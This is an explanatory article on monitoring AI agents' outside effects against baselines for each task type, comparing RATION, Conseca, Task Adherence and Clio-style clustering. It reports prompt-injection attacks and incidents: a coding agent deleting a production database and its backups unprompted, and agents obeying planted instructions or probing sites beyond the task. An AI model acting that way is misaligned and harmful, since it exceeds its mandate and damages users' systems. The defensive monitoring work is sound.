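# Inferring task type from user requests to choose the expected-effect baseline for an AI agent

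## What a task label does in effect monitoring

Effect monitoring compares what an AI agent has changed outside itself with what such an agent normally changes. Many organisations give one agent several kinds of work, and what is normal differs between them. A person or program therefore has to decide what kind of task the user has asked for before the comparison can be very useful.

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model picks the next step, and the tools carry it out by searching files, running code or writing to a database. The notice covers only agents that can affect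 "external state", which means making persistent changes outside the agent system. This section uses *effect* slightly more broadly, to mean any change or contact the agent makes outside itself, such as deleting a file, altering a record or emailing an outside address. A *run* is everything the agent does from receiving a user's request until it finishes or stops.

Some effects alarm anyone who sees them. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the whole production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups. It did this with one call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment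 after acting autonomously* reports that it ran into a problem with credentials and tried to solve it unprompted.

Most effects are more ambiguous than that, because the same measurement can be normal for one request and a sign of trouble for another. Suppose a company uses one agent on its customer records and sorts the work into three *task types*, categories whose runs should have similar effects. In "inspect" runs the agent looks things up, in "update" runs it corrects entries, and in "clean up" runs it removes duplicates and dead accounts. The measured effect is the number of records that a run changes or deletes. If a run deletes 40 records, only the request shows whether that is normal. It is normal if the user asked the agent to clear out the duplicates from last month's import. If the user asked which customers have no phone number on file, something has gone wrong. The agent may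 have misread the request or followed an instruction that an outsider planted in one of the records.

### From request to alert

A monitor that takes the request into account works through seven steps.

1. A request arrives: "Correct the postcodes for these six accounts."
2. A *request classifier*, a program or model that reads the request, returns a *task label*, here "update". A request that matches none of the listed types gets a *fallback type*.
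3. The label selects an *expected-effect baseline*, a description of the effects normal for that task type, which the organisation usually builds from past runs.
4. The agent acts.
5. The monitor measures the effects, in this case by counting changed and deleted records.
6. The monitor compares the count with the *threshold* that belongs to the baseline.
7. If the count is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alert and someone investigates. Otherwise the run passes without comment.

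A task label is a judgement about which category, or task type, a run belongs to, and it can be wrong. The classifier has to base the label on what the user asked for. If it waited until the agent had finished and inferred the task from what the agent did, a run that deleted 40 records would look like a clean-up, and the monitor would not flag the deletions.

The comparison in step 6 normally happens after the effects, sometimes too late to prevent damage. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, 38% of which complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly fire. For those agents, an alert can only prompt a repair after the damage is done. One remedy is to delay the effects until the comparison is complete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)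 describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and tests it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive side effect. In one task, Anthropic's model Claude saw that a lint command, which checks code for style errors, had deleted two files. Claude judged this "unusual for a linting tool" and undid the change. In another, it saw that a source directory had disappeared and took this for normal deployment behaviour. Both times Claude judged the effect against the kind of task, without an explicit baseline. The second judgement left a destructive change in place, but the change was still in the staging area, where the user could reject it.

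A common choice for the threshold is a percentile of past runs. The 99th percentile, for example, is the value that 99 runs in 100 do not exceed. Suppose the company has kept figures on its last 1,000 runs, all of them satisfactory.

| Task type | Past runs | Mean records changed | Standard deviation | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 700 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Update | 200 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
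| Clean up | 100 | 60 | 35 | 150 |
| All runs together | 1,000 | 7 | 21 | 110 |

A monitor without task labels would use the bottom row. Its threshold of 110 comes entirely from clean-up work, because the ten largest runs in the thousand were all clean-ups. An "inspect" run that deletes 40 records stays far below that threshold, so it is a *missed alert*, a run with inappropriate effects that raises no alert. One clean-up run in ten goes over 110 and raises an alert, although the user wanted exactly that much deleted. This is a *false alert*, an alert on a run whose effects were appropriate to the request.

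With a separate threshold for each task type, the "inspect" run raises an alert when it deletes its first record. The total number of alerts need not change. With each threshold at the 99th percentile for its type, the thousand past runs would have produced about ten alerts: seven on "inspect", two on "update" and one on "clean up". The single threshold of 110 would also have produced ten. Using separate thresholds shifts the alerts from large but routine clean-ups to runs that are unusual for their type.

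A percentile threshold determines how often ordinary runs exceed it, but not how many harmful runs the monitor catches. At the 99th percentile, about one ordinary run in 100 exceeds it, however good or bad the agent is. A count also doesn't show which records the agent touched. A clean-up run that deletes the wrong 40 customers has a normal count, so the monitor will miss it even with the right label and a well-built baseline.

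### The comparison in formal terms

A monitor without labels asks how probable an effect is among all runs, P(effect). A monitor with labels asks how probable it is among runs of the same type, P(effect | task type), where the bar means "given". The first quantity is a weighted average of the second:

P(effect) = Σ P(task type) × P(effect | task type)

with the sum running over all the types. Say that 70 of the 100 past clean-ups changed 40 records or more and that no other run did. Then P(40 or more) is 7%, which is hardly rare. Given "clean up" it is 70%, and given "inspect" it is zero in 700 runs. *Out of Context* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection with several kinds of sensor data, puts the general point this way: rarity in the overall distribution is not equivalent to abnormality in context, and a model of the overall distribution can mask the anomalies that depend on context.

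The alert rule changes accordingly. In place of one threshold τ for every run, each task type t has its own threshold τ(t), and a run raises an alert when its effect exceeds τ(t). King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, state the same rule for contexts of any kind and explain the gain by splitting the variance, the usual measure of spread:

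Var(effect) = average variance within task types + variance between the types' means

A single baseline for all task types has to allow for variation both within and between types, whereas a baseline for one type has to allow only for the variation within it. In the records example, the average variance within types is about 124 and the variance between their means is about 316, so differences between types account for about 72% of the total variance of 440.

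A task label doesn't reduce the variance for every task type, though. King and colleagues expect the variance within a context to be typically much smaller than the total variance, and this holds for "inspect" and "update". For "clean up", the standard deviation is 35, so the variance is 1,225, nearly three times the total. The monitor therefore allows larger deviations in runs labeled "clean up" than it would under a single baseline, and mislabeling an "inspect" request as "clean up" can hide the kind of deletion the monitor is meant to find.

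Simple statistics are enough for this. *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that its sophisticated scoring method sometimes beat a plain z-score by only a modest margin. A z-score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. A run that changes 40 records is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for all runs, which few people would investigate. It is nearly 12 above the mean for "update" runs, and a little over half a standard deviation below the mean for "clean up" runs. Almost every past "inspect" run changed nothing, so the standard deviation is too close to zero for the z-score to be useful, and a percentile is safer.

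### Where the idea comes from

Computer security has used baselines of normal behaviour since the 1980s. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace the approach to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, which rested on the idea that malicious behaviour looks different from normal use. SRI's intrusion detector, NIDES, kept a statistical "profile" of the normal, expected behaviour of each user, group and remote host. A task-type baseline depends on what someone has asked for rather than who is acting, and this difference matters more when one agent does everybody's work under one account.

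Song, Wu and colleagues introduced the general method in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (2007). They were concerned that people stop using detection software if it returns too many unremarkable cases. They therefore separated the attributes that can indicate an anomaly from "environmental" attributes, which no user would find suspicious in themselves but which change what one should expect of the others. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) summarises the method, which models each group of attributes as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, learns how the attributes that can indicate an anomaly depend on the environmental ones, and reports the cases that do not fit that dependence. In the records example, the task type is the environmental attribute. A request to inspect records is not suspicious in itself, but it changes how many deletions one should expect.

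*Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), uses the term "contextual anomaly" and illustrates it with credit card spending. If a person normally spends $100 a week on shopping, spending $1,000 is normal in Christmas week but an anomaly in a week in July. The survey adds that the context has to be part of how the problem is formulated, and that contextual techniques are difficult to apply when the context is not easy to define. This difficulty affects agent monitoring because, unlike the date of a purchase, the type of a task usually isn't recorded and has to be inferred from the user's request.

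The available tests of how much context helps a detector come from other fields, and their results are encouraging but not decisive. King and colleagues tested one detector with and without a context variable on eight datasets, including ones on bank marketing, census returns and network intrusions. The average AUCROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, was 0.797 with context and 0.760 without. Most of that difference comes from a single small dataset on solar flares, where the score rose from 0.678 to 0.895. The average gain on the other seven was about 0.01, and context made the detector worse on two of them. The right context variable was rarely obvious, and King and colleagues had to search for it by training a trial model on each candidate.

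A test on medical data is closer to the monitoring of decisions. In *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems*, an older workshop paper that appeared online only recently, Valko, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for unusual decisions to treat pneumonia patients at home or in hospital. Three physicians reviewed 100 cases and found 23 of the decisions anomalous. With at most one false alarm allowed per 20 normal cases, a simple statistical model that learned from all 2,286 other patients caught on average 11.6% of the anomalous decisions. Learning only from the 40 most similar patients improved detection, but the model still missed most of the anomalies, catching between 16.4% and 17.6% depending on how the researchers measured similarity.

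### How security teams rate their own baselines

In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reported a survey on this kind of monitoring, commissioned by the vendor Abnormal AI. IT Brew gives the sample as 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Roughly half said they kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

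These are self-ratings, and Abnormal AI sells behavioural security, so it benefits if buyers think they need help. The answers also concern baselines for agents in general, not how many teams keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, though that number is presumably much smaller. The respondents' complaints are still informative. The obstacles they named most often were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity, and just over half said that it typically took at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly of any kind to resolving it. When alerts take that long to resolve, ten in a thousand runs is a significant load, and which runs they fall on matters a good deal.

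More basically, the monitoring sequence requires the organisation to connect an effect to the request behind it. Help Net Security notes that a log entry shows that an agent opened a file, but the assignment is needed to explain whether the agent had a reason to. Many organisations cannot yet make that connection. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, another vendor's research arm, in which only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from the first instruction to the outcome. Without that trace, the monitor may have an exact count of deleted records but no request to label.

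## Deciding whether to judge runs by task type

A baseline for each task type is one way to catch inappropriate effects. An organisation could also keep a single baseline for all work. It could have a model write a new policy for each request, listing the permitted actions. Or it could have a model decide whether the request calls for each action the agent proposes.

If a user asks the agent that works on customer records to clear out the duplicates from last month's import, the shared baseline lets the run change 110 records before it raises an alert, and the "clean up" baseline allows 150. A policy written for this request might permit deletions only among records imported last month, but it would probably not limit how many, because the user gave no limit. A model that compares actions with the request would approve or flag each deletion individually.

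The shared baseline uses every past run and avoids labelling errors because it needs no labels. A baseline for each task type supplies a number from real runs where the user gave none, but the organisation has to label requests correctly and divide its history among the types. A policy for each request can fit that request more closely than any type could, and direct comparison can take account of what the agent has discovered along the way. Neither needs a history, and both rely on a model's fresh judgement instead of a fixed number.

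### Whether different tasks have different effects

Task types are useful only if runs of different types differ more than runs of the same type. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that they do in *AgentSpy*. They ran the coding agent Codex three times on each of 77 tasks with each of three language models. From outside the agent, they recorded which commands it ran, which files it read or wrote and which network hosts it contacted. They scored how alike the runs were from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). With one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, while sets that mixed in runs of another task scored 0.30. Across all three models, runs of the same task were more alike than a mixed set in 92.2% of comparisons.

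This test was easy, however, because Bühler and colleagues paired each task with the one whose guidance was least like its own. The result is therefore weak evidence about closely related types such as "inspect" and "update". The score also doesn't reflect total amounts. A run that contacts two hosts 10 times and 2 times counts as identical to one that contacts them 20 times and 4 times, but a threshold depends on that difference. Reading a file also has the same weight in the score as changing one.

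The score of 0.60 for repeated runs also shows how much an agent's behaviour varies when the request stays the same. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. All three runs with one model passed every test, but one of them used the download program curl 32 times and searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, which the other two never did. A task type covers many different requests, so its runs will probably vary even more, and its baseline has to allow for that variation.

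A run can produce a correct result and still include activity unrelated to the task. Bühler and colleagues looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the tests, and two reviewers flagged 16 of them for such activity. Most often the agent had contacted a service that the task did not call for. An organisation that builds its baselines from every run with a correct result will count these contacts as normal.

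Like the similarity scores, a study of computing load suggests that runs differ by task type. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Claude Code on five benchmarks, using two open-weight models with reasoning switched on and off. On GAIA, which sets general research questions, fetching web pages made up 42.3% of the tool calls in one configuration. On DABStep, which sets data analysis tasks, shell commands made up 50.5% to 87.8%. In several configurations on DABStep and on a software engineering benchmark, the share of calls that executed commands or changed files rose from roughly 20–40% in the first quarter of the run to 80–100% in the last, while on GAIA the agent kept gathering information almost to the end. Tool calls are only a rough guide to effects, though, since a shell command can search a file or delete it.

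The same figures also depend on the model and its configuration. On ADE-Bench, a set of data analytics tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Google's Gemma averaged 18 turns per task with reasoning on and 109 with reasoning off. Without reasoning, more than half of its tool calls were attempts to edit files, and 95.4% of those attempts failed. A baseline from one configuration would be useless for the other, so an organisation needs a separate baseline for each combination of task type, model and configuration.

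### How RATION sets limits by category

The published system closest to a baseline for each task type is RATION (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026). It assigns each request to a type and takes its thresholds from past runs of that type. Its purpose is to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. RATION is a form of access control, so it checks actions before they happen, whereas an effect monitor usually measures them afterwards.

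In preparation, a language model groups past requests into a small number of categories by what the user wanted to accomplish. For each category, RATION then builds an allow-list of every tool the agent used in past runs that contained no attack. It also sets thresholds on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the values in those past runs. If a category has fewer than 20 runs, the threshold is the largest value among them, so one odd run can determine it.

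When a new request arrives, a model compares it with the category descriptions and picks the best match, or a fallback if nothing matches. The model then extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails. It may not add limits of its own.

A deterministic program, one that always gives the same answer for the same input, then checks every tool call before it takes effect. The program blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that is not on the allow-list. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the request needs it. The program also raises that threshold by half to avoid interrupting the agent again immediately. The agent may then propose the same action again. Of the three quantities, only the number of calls that write data or contact a third party resembles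 an effect, since the other two measure effort.

### Categories compared with whole domains

Du and colleagues tested how much the categories contribute by replacing them with one policy for a whole domain. They ran the test on the Telecom part of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in 14 domains, and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in shopping, software hosting and daily life.

| Benchmark | Attack success, policy per category | Attack success, policy per domain |
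|---|---|---|
| DTap Telecom | 6.4% (± 3.0) | 7.5% |
| AgentDyn | 1.4% (± 1.0) | 2.1% |

The categories did better both times, but the differences are small. Both results for the whole-domain policy fall inside the category policy's 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets. Du and colleagues give no interval for the whole-domain policy. They repeated the main evaluation five times, and the category policy then averaged 6.7% and 1.8%, which narrows both gaps. Both policies faced the same attacks, so comparing them attack by attack might still reveal a real difference. On the published figures, the advantage of categories over domains is plausible but unproven. Wrong labels probably don't explain why it is so small, since Du and colleagues inspected 100 category assignments and found them consistent with the requests.

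However, a domain is already a coarse task label. The whole-domain policy for Telecom draws only on telecom runs, so it need not cover agents that write code or book travel. The test therefore compares coarse labels with finer ones (Telecom had only three categories besides the fallback). Du and colleagues do not report testing a single policy for all 14 domains, which would be equivalent to one shared baseline. If an organisation already knows which department or application a request comes from, their result suggests starting with that label and adding finer types only where they change the alerts.

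### How much the user's own limits contribute

Most of RATION's protection came from the limits that users stated in their requests. Du and colleagues showed this by switching on the controls one after another and measuring how often attacks still succeeded.

| Controls switched on | DTap Telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
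| Stated limits on totals as well | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Allow-list for the category as well | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Thresholds for the category as well | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The stated limits account for 77% of the total reduction on Telecom and 85% on AgentDyn. The test order favours them, because any attack that several controls could have stopped was credited to the earliest one. The allow-lists and thresholds might have shown much larger reductions if tested on their own.

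The thresholds are the part of RATION most like an expected-effect baseline, and their results are mixed. They made no difference to attack success on Telecom. On AgentDyn they cut attack success from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. When Du and colleagues replaced the 95th percentile with the 80th or with the largest past value, attack success changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

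Prompt injection may be a poor test of thresholds, because a planted instruction often demands a different kind of action, such as an email to a stranger, which a limit on recipients stops at the first attempt. Thresholds on counts should matter more when an agent does too much of something that looks reasonable. Du and colleagues also ran a small test of this, with no attacker. In 12 web tasks, the page the user had named returned a "not found" error. The undefended agent then did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, mostly by probing other addresses on the site. The best competing defence reduced this to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero. This result is more relevant to effect monitoring, but 12 tasks are few, and the test did not separate the effect of the categories from that of the stated limits.

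### A policy for every request

If the baseline depends largely on the user's own words, an organisation might prefer to drop task types and derive the whole baseline from the request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a framework developed at Google that takes this approach. A language model receives the request, the agent's tool documentation and whatever context the developer trusts, such as folder names and email addresses. It does not see the text of incoming emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. The model writes a policy that specifies which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, and gives a reason for each rule. An ordinary program then enforces the policy.

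In one example, the user, Alice, asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with fixed policies on 20 office tasks, running each five times. An agent with no policy completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade every change, since all the tasks required writing something. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, but it also followed instructions in a planted email to forward security reports. With Conseca it completed 12.0, and the policy blocked the forwarding in every task except one that explicitly told the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The test is small and uses invented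 data, but it shows that one rule for all work, like a single threshold, is too strict for some tasks or too loose for others. It doesn't show that a policy for each request is better than a policy for each task type, because it didn't include a policy for each task type.

Conseca also judges actions one at a time, without a baseline for their total effect. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that flooding an inbox is harmful even though sending one email is harmless. Even if the policy could limit totals, the model would often have to invent the limit, because only earlier runs show how many records a clean-up normally changes.

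The RATION tests included Progent, another system that writes a policy for each request. Du and colleagues found that on AgentDyn, Progent held attack success to 2.2%, but the agent completed only 4.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 57.3% under RATION. On DTap as a whole, Progent interfered much less, but 31.1% of attacks succeeded, versus 16.5% under RATION. Compared with an undefended agent in the Telecom domain, Progent used more than two and a half times as many tokens and RATION used a third more. These are the RATION team's own tests of a rival. They also compare two complete systems that both take limits from the request, so they can't isolate the value of categories.

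Policies also vary when a model writes them anew each time. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model write policies several times for the same functions in four applications, with its temperature, which controls how random its output is, set to zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies had an average similarity of only about 0.76. They were more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). The experiment repeated functions, such as sending an email, rather than user requests, so it is indirect evidence about systems like Conseca. Two policies can also differ in their wording and still permit the same actions. But if the limits change between identical requests, an alert may reflect a change in the policy rather than in the agent's behaviour, and nobody can improve a policy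 that exists for only one run.

Gong and colleagues' system, CSAgent, therefore stores policies in advance and indexes them by function and user intent. For file deletion, one policy covers requests to remove a particular file and requires that the user has named it. Another covers requests to clean up temporary files and requires that the file is in a temporary folder and old enough. When a request arrives, a model selects the intents that apply, which amounts to labelling the task. Conseca's policies can take seconds to write, so Tsai and Bagdasarian similarly suggest that a developer could store policies for common contexts and reuse them.

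### Comparing each action with the request

Microsoft offers a direct comparison through a service called Task Adherence, which is in preview. The developer sends it a list of the agent's tools and the conversation so far, including the tool calls the agent plans to make. If the service detects a mismatch with what the user wanted, it returns "true" and a reason. Otherwise, it returns "false". The developer decides whether to block the action or ask a person.

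In one example in the documentation, a customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent prepares to change their data plan. In another, a user asks the agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent prepares to send it. The service flags this because the user did not say to send the email. A baseline would probably miss that mistake, since sending one email is normal for a run that deals with correspondence. Comparing actions directly with the request is better suited to catching actions of the wrong kind, particularly when a single action causes the harm.

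The service is less suited to detecting excessive actions. If an agent deletes 400 records as duplicates, every deletion may look like a step towards what the user asked for, and the service returns no score on which an organisation could set a threshold. Long runs are also a problem, because the service accepts at most 100,000 characters. The software engineering runs that Yuan and colleagues measured accumulated about 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on average, which is more than 200,000 characters at three or four characters to a token, so a developer would have to shorten the history. The history can also contain text from an attacker, which Bühler and colleagues note can mislead a model that judges a run. A request classifier avoids this problem if it reads only the request, before the agent has opened anything.

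Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the service is right. The closest figures are for AttriGuard, which permits a tool call only if the agent would still make it when outside content has less influence. On DTap, Du and colleagues found that AttriGuard reduced attack success from 38.7% to 26.6%, but also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 65.7% to 58.0%. AttriGuard works differently from Task Adherence, so these figures can only suggest that checking each action against the request lets some attacks through and lowers task completion.

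### When task types are worth their cost

Some effects are unacceptable in any task, so the same rules against them can apply to every task. Bühler and colleagues tested a fixed set of rules against reading private keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, gaining extra privileges and contacting unapproved hosts. The agent carried out a planted instruction in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of these with no false alerts in the other 32 runs. In the four runs the rules missed, the agent had added a malicious remote address to a code repository's settings. Adding a remote address is expected in some tasks and suspicious in others, so a rule against it has to depend on the task.

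Task types are most useful when an effect is acceptable in some kinds of work but not others, or when the acceptable amount varies with the work. They add less when users state their own limits. If a user writes "Refund this customer, at most $50", a monitor should use $50 as the threshold, because it is better than any threshold derived from past runs. Most requests to inspect, correct or tidy up records don't include such a limit.

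The organisation also needs enough past runs of each type. With the method RATION uses, the 95th percentile is just the largest past value until a type has 20 runs, and the same is true of the 99th percentile until it has 100. Artificial runs are a doubtful substitute. When Du and colleagues built their policies from model-generated requests, attack success rose by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks, but on one of them, ASB, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. For a rare task type, a shared baseline or a person's approval may be safer than a threshold based on a handful of runs.

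An organisation can check most of this on its own logs before it builds a classifier. It can label a few hundred past runs by hand, including any that went wrong, and apply both the shared threshold and the separate thresholds for each task type to them. If the separate thresholds catch bad runs that the shared one misses, or produce many fewer false alerts, the types are probably worth maintaining. If the alerts are nearly the same, the shared baseline is the better choice because it doesn't depend on labelling runs correctly.

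## Drawing up the list of task types

An organisation that judges runs by task type needs a list of types before it can label anything. The list also limits what the monitor can detect. If a type includes both harmless and drastic work, its threshold has to be high enough to allow the drastic work, and every harmless request with that label gets the same allowance.

### Sorting by effect instead of topic

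Topic is a poor guide to a task's effects, though people tend to sort work by it. Suppose a finance team's agent receives two requests, "What did we pay this supplier last year?" and "Pay this supplier's outstanding invoice." They concern the same supplier, share several words and may need the same records, but only the second moves money. If both fall under a type called "supplier payments", the baseline will treat a payment as normal for either request, and the monitor will raise no alert if the agent answers the question and then also pays an invoice.

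Sorting by topic can also separate requests that belong together. "Remove the duplicate customers" and "Remove the duplicate suppliers" concern different records, but if both usually delete a few dozen, they can share one baseline based on more runs.

An organisation should define task types by their effects. Does the agent only read, or does it change something? Does it delete anything? Does information or money leave the organisation? Can someone undo the result? These questions identify the kind of effect. The organisation should also ask how much a normal run changes, which it can answer only from past runs.

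The categories that Du and colleagues published for RATION come close to this in places. On the DTap benchmark they list two to five categories for each of the 14 domains, plus a fallback. The five for work on files form a grid:

| What happens to the files | Without email or Slack | With email or Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent only reads them | File inspection | Collaborative file work |
| Agent creates, changes or moves them | File maintenance | Collaborative file work |
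| Agent deletes some | System administration | Delegated system administration |

A request's topic has almost no effect on its category. A request about holiday photos and one about tax returns fall into the same category if both ask the agent to move files without deleting or sending any. The finance categories would also separate the two supplier requests. "Research" covers analysis and reporting the findings, "payments" covers PayPal payments, invoices and refunds, "trading" covers buying and selling assets, and "operations" covers requests that combine several kinds of financial action. In a banking domain from another benchmark, "account review" covers only requests that change nothing.

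RATION did not aim for this result, since it groups requests by the user's goal and its prompt doesn't mention effects. The goal often determines the effect, as when a user wants a file deleted, but not always. For customer relationship software, the model produced a category called "CRM records", which covers both reading and modifying records as long as the agent contacts nobody. This category would merge the "inspect" and "update" types from the earlier example of an agent that works on customer records. With 700 "inspect" runs and 200 "update" runs in one type, the 99th percentile would be about ten records, so an agent asked only to look something up could change ten records without an alert.

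The categories for the ASB benchmark are based on topic alone. Each of its ten domains is a profession, and each profession has a single category. "System administration" includes both monitoring systems and patching them, and "e-commerce management" includes both analysing sales and managing stock. Attack success still fell from 46.8% to zero under RATION, so topic categories did not prevent the system from working. But Du and colleagues did not test the parts of RATION separately on this benchmark, and the limits that users stated in their requests may account for most of the drop.

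### Taxonomies made to describe use

The largest existing lists of tasks come from studies of how people use AI. Adopting one could save an organisation effort, but these lists were made to answer questions other than which baseline to use.

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, written for Anthropic's Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million conversations with the chatbot Claude to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They arranged its nearly 20,000 task statements in a tree and had a model work down from the broad branches to the best match. They wanted to find out which occupations' tasks people bring to AI. Computer and mathematical occupations came first, with 37.2% of queries.

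It is hard to predict an agent's effects from an occupational task statement. For example, Handa and colleagues mention maintaining student records as a task for language teachers. An agent doing this may look up a grade, correct an address or delete the records of everyone who has left, so the statement covers "inspect", "update" and "clean up". The taxonomy also makes distinctions a monitor doesn't need, because correcting an address has the same effect in a school, a clinic or a shop. The conversations don't supply the missing information either, since the researchers could not observe what users did with Claude's answers.

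A more recent study does cover consequences. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 along 17 *facets*, which are attributes such as the user's request, the country or the user's reaction to the answer. One facet sorts requests by topic into 185 clusters under nine broad domains. For another, task criticality, a model judges whether the task is reversible, who outside the conversation will see the result, and how much harm an error could do. It then assigns each conversation to one of four tiers, from "ephemeral" to "high stakes".

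Criticality varied a good deal within topics. Legal and financial guidance had the highest average and academic coursework the lowest, yet only about 24% of legal and financial conversations were high-stakes. Topic therefore helps predict the stakes but doesn't determine them, which supports keeping topic and stakes separate in a list of task types.

The criticality tiers describe what might follow if the user acts on the answer, rather than types of effect, because Shao and colleagues excluded traffic from Anthropic's agent products. An agent that drafts a contract may be doing high-stakes work, but it creates only one new document. Deleting 150 duplicate customers has a large effect, even though it may count as routine internal work. The model's ratings have also had little testing. Shao and colleagues compared them with their own labels on ten conversations per facet, found 56% agreement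 at first, and then adjusted the instructions until the model got the same ten right. An organisation can borrow the questions about reversibility and outside visibility, but it should ask them about the agent's actions.

### From past requests to draft types

If the organisation logs requests, it can derive its task types from them. The best-documented procedure is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having people read them. The steps below adapt Clio to task types and add a final step that Clio does not have.

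1. A language model summarises each past request in a sentence.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meaning lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k groups.
4. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a name and a short description.
5. The model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with broad categories at the top.
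6. The organisation looks up the effects of the past runs in each group and merges groups whose effects do not differ.

Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question put to the summarising model in step 1 controls which conversations end up close together. Suppose three users write "Which customers have no phone number?", "Add the missing phone numbers from this list" and "Delete the customers with no phone number". If the question is about the topic, all three summaries become something like "customers without phone numbers" and will probably land in one cluster. If the question is what the agent should read, change, delete or send, the summaries become "look up customer records", "add details to customer records" and "delete customer records", which are easier to separate.

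Clio summarises whole conversations. For task types, the model should see only the request, as the classifier will.

K-means then looks for the grouping in which the embeddings lie as close as possible to the centres of their clusters. If xᵢ is the embedding of request i, Cⱼ is the set of requests in cluster j and μⱼ is the mean of their embeddings, the algorithm tries to minimise

Σⱼ Σ_{i in Cⱼ} ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

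where j runs from 1 to k and ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖ is the distance between a request and the centre of its cluster. The usual method starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every request to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its requests, and repeats both operations until nothing changes. No repetition can increase the sum, but the method can stop at a grouping that is not the best one, so analysts run it from several starting points and keep the lowest total.

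The organisation can't choose the number of clusters, k, by minimising the objective, because the lowest achievable sum falls as k rises and reaches zero when every request has its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues set k according to the size of the dataset and often use thousands of clusters. They also describe conversations as a continuous spread of types without clear gaps between them. Some boundaries will therefore be arbitrary, and getting 40 clusters from k-means is no evidence that 40 kinds of work exist. It is safer to start with too many clusters, since merging two is easier than noticing that one contains two kinds of work.

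Clio's own tests suggest that the steps up to the hierarchy work well for topics. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories, and Clio put 94% of them in the right one. It placed 84% correctly in a similar set about harmful topics, where some categories overlapped. When people checked clusters of real conversations, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost only $48.81 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the summaries.

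Those figures measure how well Clio recovers topics. Nobody appears to have measured how well the same procedure recovers groups with similar effects. In long conversations with several topics, the summaries sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for, which could matter more when grouping by effect. If a request ends with "and then delete the old ones" and the summary omits those words, the request is grouped with harmless work.

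To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters with few conversations or few users, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. An organisation should not copy this rule for task types without checking which tasks it removes. Closing the year-end accounts or restoring a database from a backup may happen only a few times, but these tasks can have the largest effects. Someone who knows the work should add such tasks by hand. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *Cliopatra* that cluster summaries can leak private details from individual conversations, so the organisation should restrict who can read them.

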